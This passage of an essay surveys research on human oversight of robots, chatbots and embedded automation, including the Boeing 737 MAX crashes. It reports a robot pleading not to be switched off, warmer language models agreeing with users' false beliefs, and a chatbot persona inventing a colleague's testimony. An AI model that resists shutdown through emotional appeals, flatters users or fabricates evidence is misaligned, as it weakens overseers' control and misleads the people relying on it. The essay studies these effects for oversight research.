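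### Where a robot's eyes lead

People tend to look at a robot's head first. *Age-Related Differences in Fixation Pattern on a Companion Robot* describes an experiment by Dziergwa and colleagues in which participants looked at a humanoid robot's head first and longest. But a robot's eyes may hold attention less well than a person's. In the 2021 study *Mind the Eyes*, participants looked longer at a human's eyes than at a humanoid robot's when both behaved the same way.

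*Impact of anthropomorphic robot design on trust and attention in industrial human-robot interaction* (Onnasch and Hildebrandt, 2021) compared an industrial robot with and without a human-like design. The human-like design drew people's gaze away from the task area. It also made the robot seem less reliable and didn't raise trust. The trust result contrasts with the meta-analysis in which human-like robots were trusted more, perhaps because a face seems out of place on a factory tool. People who think a robot is unreliable have more reason to check its work, but a distracting face makes checking harder.

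Eyes can also help people if they show where the robot is about to move. Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023), in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI*, tested this on a screen with 39 people. A pair of eyes or arrows turned towards one of eight positions, and 0.42 seconds later a letter appeared, which participants had to identify by pressing a key. The letter appeared where the cue pointed in about 80% of trials. These are the average reaction times in milliseconds:

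| Cue | Letter where the cue pointed | Letter elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract robot eyes, "cross" design | 642 | 781 |
| Abstract robot eyes, "pixel" design | 683 | 802 |
| Arrows | 694 | 824 |
| Photographed human eyes | 725 | 900 |

People reacted faster with either pair of robot eyes than with the photographed human eyes, possibly because the robot eyes had stronger contrast. The robot eyes had no statistically reliable advantage over the arrows. All four cues slowed people down when they pointed the wrong way.

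People follow another's gaze with little effort, so a gaze cue tied to the task can show them where to look next. Decorative eyes may attract the same glance without giving any information. If they also turn in directions unrelated to the robot's movements, they can draw attention to the wrong place. Onnasch and colleagues therefore warn that such eyes may distract people from their main task.

The benefit was smaller with a real robot. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) asked 42 people to predict which of six coloured squares a robot arm was moving towards. The robot's display showed abstract eyes, arrows or nothing. People shown the eyes took 2.87 seconds on average to first look at the correct square, compared with 3.30 seconds for those shown a blank display. But they didn't choose a square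 significantly sooner or trust the robot more. Some couldn't tell whether the eyes indicated the front or the back row, so they waited for the arm to confirm it.

Eye tracking showed that people with the robot eyes looked at the display about 1.6 times per movement, for about a quarter of a second each time, or 0.4 seconds in total. People with a blank display looked at it for less than 0.1 seconds. By this rough estimate, the eyes took up about 0.3 extra seconds and brought people's gaze to the target about 0.4 seconds sooner. Decorative eyes that attracted as many glances would take up the same 0.3 seconds without bringing people's gaze to the target any sooner.

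The researchers also made the eyes and arrows point to the wrong square in two trials. Only nine of the 28 people who had these cues noticed. The errors didn't measurably slow their predictions, probably because most of them rarely used the cues. Eleven of the 42 participants thought the arm itself had moved wrongly, when it had only taken a curved path. Apparently, people can avoid being misled by a faulty signal without noticing the fault, so they won't report it.

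Robot eyes would probably help a care worker more with false alarms than with missed falls. If the night robot turned its eyes towards the resident it had flagged as fallen, she could quickly see whether the alarm was right. But it can't look towards a fall it hasn't detected, and its gaze might draw her attention away from that fall to the other side of the room.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

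People can look in the right place and still miss an error. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurry except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students inspected and for how long.

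One group worked alone. The other received boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. In the first three blocks of 80 images, Panda's marks were always right. In the last block, it marked 19 defects and missed five.

Both groups uncovered around 90% of the image area, took about the same time, reported similar effort and felt similarly responsible for the task. But people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five critical defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

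Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept moving the square over the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. They cite an earlier experiment in which people called up the information they needed to detect an automated aid's error but still missed it. In another study, pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. In the chain of oversight, people still checked but were less likely to recognise an error. A care home that counts how often staff open video clips would not detect this problem unless it also included some clips with known errors.

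Looking without attending is only one possible explanation. Another is that the solo group had more practice, because they had spent three blocks finding defects without help. The evidence for a difference is also fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would put it slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a robot's body either. Both groups watched a demonstration of Panda before they started, then worked behind a partition. They could hear the robot at first, but it finished after about 30 minutes and they worked for about 90. While working, the second group could see the robot only in a photograph on the screen. Software that produced the same marks might have had the same effect, since people tend to check less when automation has been reliable. Cymek and colleagues recommend testing AI without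 a body.

Less attentive checking still left the robot and person together with far fewer misses than a person alone. The researchers scripted Panda's performance, so these figures say little about real inspection robots, but they show how the errors combine:

| Who inspects the boards | Defects missed out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | About 19 |
| Robot alone | 5 |
| Robot, then person, as measured | 1.7 |
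| Robot, then person as attentive as the solo group | 0.8 |

The third row assumes that people kept all of the robot's correct marks. Lower attention doubled the number of defects that both inspectors missed, but a factory that removed the robot in response would miss many more.

### Checking after another person

People may also check less carefully after a human colleague. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy* (Cymek, 2024) studied double-checking in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists often read the same X-ray. Participants searched noisy images for a rare letter E, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair.

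In an experiment with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed their partner had made. The marks were correct for three blocks and absent from the fourth, which left nine letters to find. Second inspectors found an average of 3.05 and solo inspectors 3.21, which is not a significant difference. But second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks (7.0 against 8.9 seconds). Solo inspectors spent 7.6 seconds.

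Detection dropped much more after the robot than after the human, but this doesn't mean that robots make people less attentive, because the tasks were different. The marks also disappeared completely in the last block of the human experiment, which may have alerted the second inspectors, while Panda kept marking most of the defects. In an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey, people who had other tasks to do checked far less after a reliable human partner and missed more faults, so busy people may loaf when they follow a colleague as well as when they follow a machine.

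In 2020, Onnasch and Panayotidis compared human and robot partners in a task where people filled gift bags with cotton balls. People performed equally well alone, with a human and with a robot. They reported the least effort with the robot, but this was only a trend.

One possible remedy is to hide the first inspector's results until the second has finished. Cymek tried this with human pairs and found no sign of loafing. The pairs found 71% of the letters, against 40% for people working alone. Two independent inspectors who each find 40% should together find about 64% (1 − 0.6²), so the pairs did at least as well as expected. However, pairs in which the second inspector saw the first's results found 67%, so hiding them brought no clear advantage. Hiding them could matter more when the second inspector is busy, or when the first is a robot that has been right for months.

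### How often people verify a chatbot

People who want to check a chatbot's answer can open its sources, search elsewhere or question the chatbot itself. Saved conversations show only the last of these. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied conversations from 2023 to 2025 that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. It used a language model to classify users' replies to claims they could have checked. In 28.7% of 368,644 cases, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

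Rates varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 71% of such answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to be in this group than those about writing (14.0% against 5.2%). People asking for technical help may find errors more easily because a faulty instruction often fails as soon as they try it.

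The 28.7% figure could be lower or higher than the real rate of checking. Some people who seemed to accept an answer may have looked it up elsewhere. Others may have typed "Are you sure?" and accepted the reply from the same system that made the claim.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, using versions available in July 2025. They rarely interacted with the references. Even for ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with poor references. Twelve students are too few for precise estimates, but their task was to judge accuracy, so people who just want an answer may click even less.

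People checked much more in an experiment on difficult medical questions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people eight prepared chatbot answers each, half of them wrong, alongside links and a search panel. Participants who saw no information about the chatbot's uncertainty clicked a link for 56% of the questions and ran a search for 34%. The researchers suggest that the medical subject and the prominent search tools encouraged checking. People may verify more when the stakes are high and the tools are easy to reach, though differences between the studies make their click rates hard to compare.

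Other participants saw a diagram that split the answer into arguments for and against a central claim, with an uncertainty score for each. They clicked links for only 32% of the questions and ran searches for 25%, though the paper's breakdown by right and wrong answers gives somewhat different rates. Neither a single score for the whole answer nor shading on uncertain words significantly reduced checking. People with the diagram may have felt they could judge the answer by its parts, without outside evidence.

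Less checking didn't make people's own answers significantly less accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time with the diagram and 66% without any uncertainty information. The questions may have been too hard to answer with a quick search. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. As with the circuit boards, people who check more may not find more errors.

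### Polish, confidence and citations

People may think a well-written answer doesn't need checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. It is less certain whether people rely on these impressions instead of checking.

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an "artifact", a finished piece of work such as a document or a program. In these conversations, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning than in the others. They were also more likely to specify what they wanted at the start. Axios' *Finish Line* (February 2026) summarised the index as showing that people question output less the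 more polished it is. But the index compared conversations with and without artifacts, which differ in more than polish. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* notes that the data are correlational. People may also test a program by running it, which the conversation wouldn't show.

A confident tone could also discourage checking, but the saved conversations suggest at most a small effect. After allowing for differences such as topic, length and model, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when an answer expressed uncertainty. For example, a ratio of 10 answers checked for every 100 accepted would rise to 11 for every 100. Tone may not have caused even this difference, because chatbots may express doubt about the questions on which people would have asked for evidence anyway.

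Citations are harder to assess because chatbots often refer to research or experts without giving a source. Biswas and Lin's software detected references to research or experts in 31.9% of answers and a web address in only 1.33%. The true gap is probably smaller, because about a third of the detected references seem to have been false positives and the saved records were missing some of the sources that users saw.

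Users questioned answers more often when the answers appealed to authority or contained links. This counts against the idea that citations simply stop people from asking questions. But sceptical users may be more likely to request sources, and the records can't show whether anyone opened the links.

In the eye-tracking study *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants' eyes rested longer on health information written by a language model than on text written by people. The researchers take this as a sign of more careful reading, but looking time may not be a reliable measure of care, since people in the circuit-board experiment missed defects without spending less time looking.

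*Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, a 2026 study of medical chatbots, found that a human-like appearance and empathetic replies each changed how users distributed their attention. Even without a face on the screen, people pay more attention to the early part of a chatbot's response than to the rest, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). A warning in the last paragraph may therefore get less attention than one at the start.

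## Obeying, overruling and switching off a faulty machine

A care worker who notices that a machine is wrong still has to refuse its instruction, cancel its decision or switch it off. In the care home's invented figures, staff failed to do so half the time with the robot and never with the ceiling sensors. Researchers have studied people's reluctance to overrule robots and chatbots, but have hardly tested whether people overrule embedded systems more readily.

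Even with robots, this step is hard to study separately, because a person who follows a bad instruction may have noticed the error and obeyed anyway, or may never have noticed it.

### Odd requests from robots

People seem to find a robot's request harder to refuse when the robot is in the room. In a 2011 experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on a live video feed. They greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to follow its instruction to throw a book into a bin when it was physically present. The difference remained when the researchers added depth information to the video, so misreading the robot's gestures on a screen probably wasn't the cause.

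Because the robot was the same in both conditions, the result is good evidence about the effect of presence, and it fits Li's conclusion that robots are more persuasive in person. It is weaker evidence about overruling errors, because participants couldn't be sure that throwing away a book, though odd, was a mistake.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), participants met a home companion robot that either worked properly or was visibly faulty, and it then made several unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked. When the robot asked participants to pour orange juice on a plant, 27 of the 40 did it, according to *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022).

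Participants' willingness to comply did depend on the request, including whether its effects could be undone. Overseers may therefore consider how much harm an error would do, even if they pay little attention to how reliable the robot has been. Salem and colleagues tested only a robot, so people might have been just as willing to pour juice onto the plant if a faulty voice assistant had asked them to.

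### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

The best-known case of people following a faulty robot is a mock fire at Georgia Tech, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Volunteers followed a robot to a conference room, and it guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly on the way. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed its direction instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had come in by.

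The researchers also tested more serious failures. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that for several volunteers the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In other trials, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency, and most people still didn't leave the way they had entered. Of the 42 volunteers in all the trials, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit, according to R&D World.

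These results don't show that 37 people obeyed an instruction they knew was wrong. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, and the familiar way out was full of smoke. Following the robot meant trusting a machine with a poor record, but that was perhaps reasonable. Washburn and colleagues add that only a third of the participants had noticed the doorway they came in by. Those who hadn't noticed it failed at the recognition step, so they never got as far as deciding whether to overrule the robot. The dark room is a better test of whether people obey an instruction they know is wrong, but only a few people faced it.

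### The same robot on a screen

The same research group got very different results in simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, put people through nearly the same scenario in a virtual office. A robot led them to a meeting room, a fire alarm went off, and they had 30 seconds to find a way out. In the emergency, 71% followed the robot if it had taken them straight to the room, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour. Most of the others in the detour group went to a marked exit nearby.

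The difference between 24% in the virtual office and everyone in the real corridor may not be due to the robot's body, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. The online participants saw no smoke. They had also just answered a question about whether the robot had guided them well, which may have made them more aware of its failure. They were also told that they could take any path without affecting their pay, so they had no reason to think that following the robot was part of the job.

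The stakes also changed how people reacted to a failure. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people went through two virtual mazes and could choose a robot guide for each. In one experiment, they could lose a bonus of up to a dollar if they were slow. In the other, they imagined an emergency and would "survive" only if they got out within a minute. The table shows how many of those who used the robot in the first maze chose it again.

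| Robot's performance in the first maze | Bonus at stake | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Led straight to the exit | 83% | 97% |
| Took a long route or stopped short of the exit | 70% | About 50% |

When only a bonus was at stake, many people kept using a robot they said they no longer trusted. Some were curious, and others thought a poor guide was better than none. In the emergency, far more people stopped using it. Robinette and colleagues suggest that these higher stakes explain why their results differ from those of Bainbridge's and Salem's experiments, in which nobody's survival was in question. That explanation can't account for the mock fire, where the danger was more vivid than in the mazes and everyone in the main experiment followed the robot.

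Pilot tests for the maze study showed that people who miss a robot's error can easily seem to be obeying it. One version of the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes before realising it had failed. The researchers dropped this version, and another that kept driving into a wall, because participants couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

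A short, well-timed message can also undo the effect of a robot's mistake. In the virtual office, some of the robots that had taken a detour displayed an apology or a promise to do better. These messages had no significant effect when shown straight after the detour, but when shown during the emergency, they brought the share of people who followed the robot back to about the level for a robot that had made no mistake. The message "This exit is closer" had the same effect, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one and nobody tried to check.

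This should worry anyone who designs alerts. If the care home's robot announced "My camera has been recalibrated" each time it reported a fall, staff who remembered last week's false alarms might stop questioning it without any evidence that it had improved. A pager could give the same message, so the risk isn't limited to robots.

### Trusting the robot or the experimenter

Volunteers may follow a robot because they trust the people running the experiment. The Georgia Tech researchers considered this. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they thought participants might have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or believed they had to follow it to complete the experiment. They also suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, but in Salem's experiment no one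 cited the robot's authority as a reason for complying.

Washburn and colleagues argue that volunteering is a small act of compliance that makes people more likely to agree to larger requests. They tested how far people would comply in a university library, where students followed a delivery robot and dropped off packages. At the end of one route, the robot stopped at an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited there for a minute. When it nudged the door, people thought it was malfunctioning.

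So volunteers don't do just anything for a robot. But this robot only beeped, and participants were unsure what they were meant to do, so the experiment is weak evidence that they would have refused a clear request. On another route, the robot stopped beside a similar emergency exit. Participants noticed the exit in six of 14 trials with the beeping robot, but in none of the six trials where the robot gave spoken directions. The samples are small, but an engaging guide may keep people from seeing the alternatives to following it.

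Another objection concerns how researchers interpret obedience. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, point out that participants in the mock fire had to say whether their decision showed that they trusted the robot, which may have prompted them to say yes. The 2024 study asked people why they would comply instead. It showed 46 people videos of two robots, one with a partly human shape and one that resembled a box on wheels:

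| Robot's request | Would comply with the semi-humanoid | Would comply with the box on wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it to the fire assembly point | 93% | 79% |
| Hand over some identification | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% |

The more human-like robot did better only in the fire scenario. Some people thought its broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, while others found the box-shaped robot cute and unthreatening. People were responding to videos, and might behave differently with the robot in front of them. Still, their answers suggest that a human-like body makes a robot easier to obey when it suits the job, and may make people warier when it doesn't.

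### Chatbots that sound like a friend

A chatbot's persona can make it seem worth listening to. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested this in August 2024 with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers saw mock-ups of WhatsApp chats with four personas. One was neutral, one reported what most health workers in the area did, one passed on stories from a fellow worker, and one spoke for the health department. Each worker judged four answers, about half of them wrong, and said whether she would follow the advice.

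| Persona | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| What most workers do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Fellow worker | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

These figures combine routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, with harder ones, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. Workers liked the friendly persona best by a wide margin and the official one least. But they accepted nearly everything the friendly persona told them. When the official persona advised them, they rejected almost all of the wrong advice and little of the correct advice.

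In interviews, workers said that the stiff official style made them slow down and compare the answer with what they knew. The friendly persona had the opposite effect. The chatbot wrongly told one worker that a child who missed a measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the chatbot said that another worker from her own health centre had given the same advice, so she assumed the rules had changed and agreed.

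Her reasoning shows why warmth may not be the whole explanation. The friendly persona invented a colleague's testimony, which would have been real evidence if true. The official persona made claims about guidelines, and these workers had an average of 15 years' experience in which to learn them. Someone without that training might well accept an official-sounding error. This could also explain why authority seems to have protected people here, while the Georgia Tech researchers suspected it of misleading people in the mock fire, where nobody had a rule to check the robot against. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the workers may have been applying a sensible habit of trusting their peers.

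Warmth can also make a system's answers less accurate. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. The experiment measured only the models, not their users, but together with the Indian results it suggests that warmer systems may make more errors that people are less inclined to reject.

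First-person language doesn't always make people less careful, and it may help oversight when a chatbot uses it to admit doubt. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

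### Switching off a machine that objects

In a 2018 study by Aike Horstmann and colleagues, participants did some tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and could then choose whether to switch it off. For about half of them, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was scared of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, and the others took longer to switch it off than people who hadn't heard the plea.

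The robot's earlier behaviour had a less predictable effect. Some participants had chatted with it socially, while others had met a purely functional machine. People hesitated longest when the functional robot objected, perhaps because they didn't expect it to plead. The timing of an appeal may matter more than whether the robot was friendly beforehand, much as the apologies in the virtual office worked only in the emergency.

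The robot wasn't malfunctioning, and leaving it on did no harm, so people had little reason to refuse its request. A care worker whose robot had blocked a fire door would have a much better reason to switch it off. A voice assistant could also make the same spoken plea. The experiment had no version without a body, so it can't show how much the robot's body added to the effect.

Users can become attached to an AI that has no body. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

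OpenAI tried again in January 2026, announcing that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though with ChatGPT's huge audience that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. There were more protests, but this time the company went ahead.

Here users put pressure on the institution that oversaw the system, whereas in Horstmann's experiment the users could switch the machine off themselves. Freire and colleagues argue that people who see a language model as a companion or an assistant readily bring to it the expectations they have of other people. They may therefore expect not to lose it without warning, as they would with a friend.

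OpenAI was replacing an old product in August 2025, and some customers had work that depended on it, so it would overstate the case to say that attachment kept a faulty machine running. In April the company had corrected the same model quickly, reversing an update within days because the new version flattered people too much. Many users had complained about the flattery. Attachment probably makes a correction hardest when users like the behaviour that the company wants to change.

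### Overruling a system with no face

Embedded AI would be the easiest form to overrule if social pressure were the only obstacle. People are unlikely to feel rude when they cancel an alert from a ceiling sensor, which doesn't stand in the doorway or plead to stay on. Residents also won't mourn the old version after a software update.

In the Indian experiment, the neutral persona had a picture of a plain robot and an impersonal style, the closest thing in these experiments to a bare pager alert. Workers still accepted 55% of its wrong advice. Removing the friendly voice solved much of the problem, but workers made many errors even without it, probably because they didn't know the right answer.

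The other obstacle is that there may be nothing to press. A robot usually has a stop button, and people can ignore or contradict a chatbot. A sensor system that calls an ambulance on its own may give the night worker no way to call it off. The last link in the chain therefore has two parts:

P(acts, if the error is recognised) = P(has a usable control) × P(uses it, if she has one)

Suppose that every worker can reach the robot's stop button but only half are willing to press it, so the probability of acting is 0.5. With the sensors, everyone is willing to cancel a call but only 40% know how, so the probability is 0.4. The earlier table assumed that everyone who spotted a sensor error could correct it. If only 40% can, the home would correct fewer than 10 sensor errors in 100 instead of 24. A cancel button on the pager would bring the number back to 24, but it wouldn't help with the robot,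 whose stop button workers can already reach.

Whether people overrule a faulty machine also depends on the controls they have. If the only way to stop the sensors is to cut the power to the whole corridor, a sensible worker will put up with a false alarm about one bed, because switching off would leave every other resident unmonitored. An observer might take this for deference to the machine. A thermostat, by contrast, has a dial, so people can change one setting without turning off the heating.

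When a detector misses a fall, staff have no instruction to refuse and no call to cancel. The worker who finds the resident on the floor has to help her and then tell someone that the detector failed. The worker may find it easier to complain about a robot that everyone has seen than about a box in the ceiling from a supplier she has never heard of.

Users who protested against the replacement of GPT-4o had noticed the change almost at once and could say what they thought of the new model. People lack this advantage when a system is hidden from them. A care home could withdraw a faulty fall detector without upsetting anybody, but it could also install a worse one, and the residents might never know.

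## Embedded automation in cockpits, clinics and background software agents

Care home residents are not expected to notice when a fall detector becomes less reliable. Pilots, doctors and programmers are trained to notice faults and are responsible for the results, but they too have missed serious faults in software that runs mostly out of sight. The software's low visibility was only part of the reason.

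### A function missing from the pilots' manuals

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. With MCAS, the MAX handled enough like earlier 737s that their pilots needed no simulator training to fly it. MCAS follows fixed rules and isn't AI in the modern sense, but it is a clear example of automation with no visible identity, since Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals and training.

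Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the crash, and its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) explains how one bad sensor could trigger MCAS. Vanes on either side of the nose measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS used only one vane at a time. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and that vane's reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

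A pilot could stop this movement with the electric trim switch on the control yoke, which also moves the stabiliser. But if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work even when the pilot was pulling back.

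The left vane on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement fitted the day before, and it read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. Other warnings indicated that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings differed. A message that the two vanes disagreed would have pointed to the real fault, but it never appeared because Boeing had mistakenly made it work only on aircraft with an optional indicator.

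About two minutes into the flight, the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS, an automatic trim system, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again and later retracted them. Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. Meanwhile, the first officer struggled to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it aloud while answering air traffic control, which gave the crew eight heading changes.

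The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The trim setting was 5.4 units, and lower numbers mean the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down.

| Seconds after the first officer took control | MCAS active | Trim setting afterwards | First officer's pull on the column | First officer's nose-up trim in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not given | 1 second |
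| 21 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds | 5 seconds |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

The first officer told the captain twice that the aircraft was descending. He trimmed too little to cancel what MCAS had done, and the aircraft dived even though his pull eventually reached 103 pounds, over the 75-pound limit in the design rules.

### The crew that recovered

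The evening before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty vane. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they landed safely. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself and turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches. The captain later turned it back on, saw the nose drop and switched it off again. The crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

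Neither crew knew about MCAS, so not knowing about it can't fully explain the crash. The crew that recovered had discussed the aircraft's earlier faults with an engineer, and a third pilot riding in the cockpit warned them that they were diving. KNKT suggests that the discussion may have helped them identify the problem. Two flights are too few to show which difference mattered most.

The recovery is also an exception to the chain of oversight, in which a person must know about a system to correct its errors. These pilots knew that the aircraft had electric trim, and the switches that turned it off also stopped MCAS. A general off switch can let people stop a function they have never heard of if they can tell roughly where the trouble is coming from. In the care home, a switch that blocked all automatic ambulance calls would let a night worker stop them without knowing which device was making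 them.

The captain who recovered control reported some of the warnings to the engineer but didn't mention the shaking column or the cut-out switches. The fault remained in the aircraft, and the next crew took off without knowing what had worked.

### Automation surprises

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots lose track of what cockpit automation is doing. They and their colleagues used the term "automation surprises", which Gouraud and colleagues describe as moments when a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. Sarter and Woods found that these surprises were especially likely when automation could act on its own and gave weak feedback about its actions.

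A system can surprise even pilots who know it well. Before a 1992 crash near Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the crew selected the wrong units for their descent, which made it far steeper than they intended. The units appeared on the selection button but not on the display, according to Gouraud and colleagues.

The French pilots knew that they were using the autopilot but misunderstood its setting. The Lion Air pilots had less information. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off, so they had good reason to think that they alone were flying. They were fighting the controls for most of the flight, so they weren't complacent either. MCAS did give some feedback, because a wheel in the cockpit spins when the stabiliser moves, but KNKT thinks the noise of the shaking control column may have drowned out the sound of the wheel.

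Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a faulty activation within three seconds and trim until the controls felt normal. Its simulator tests used a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, but the final design allowed 2.5. The tests didn't include repeated activations, or a faulty vane with all the other warnings it would cause. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that the crews' responses in the two MAX accidents had not matched Boeing's assumptions. It also criticised official guidance for lacking clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

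The second accident, in March 2019, shows that telling pilots about a system may not be enough. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, after one of its vanes gave a false reading. The NTSB points out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all MAX operators four months earlier. According to preliminary findings summarised by KNKT, the crew trimmed against the nose-down commands and used the cut-out switches, but then found that manual trim wasn't working. They seem to have recognised at least part of the problem without being able to correct it.

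Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role.

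Recognition was the step that failed most clearly in the Lion Air crash, and poor information best explains why. The crew had a false stall warning, several other alerts and no message about the vanes. Their workload made the problem harder to solve. The invisibility of MCAS made their information worse, because nobody had told them that a single bad vane could move the stabiliser. KNKT believes that knowing about MCAS would have improved their chances.

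After the crash, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the readings from both vanes and stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The new version activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back. Most of these changes make it less likely that pilots will have to rescue the aircraft, which is probably safer than relying on them to notice the fault faster.

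### Clinical scores that nobody could check at the bedside

Pilots can at least feel an aircraft dive, and a doctor can compare an AI-drafted note with what she heard in the consultation. But when she uses a risk score, she may have no sign that it is wrong, because it predicts something that hasn't happened yet.

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited a commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses. At the hospital they studied, the programme automatically identified patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and doctors considered those with somewhat lower scores. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

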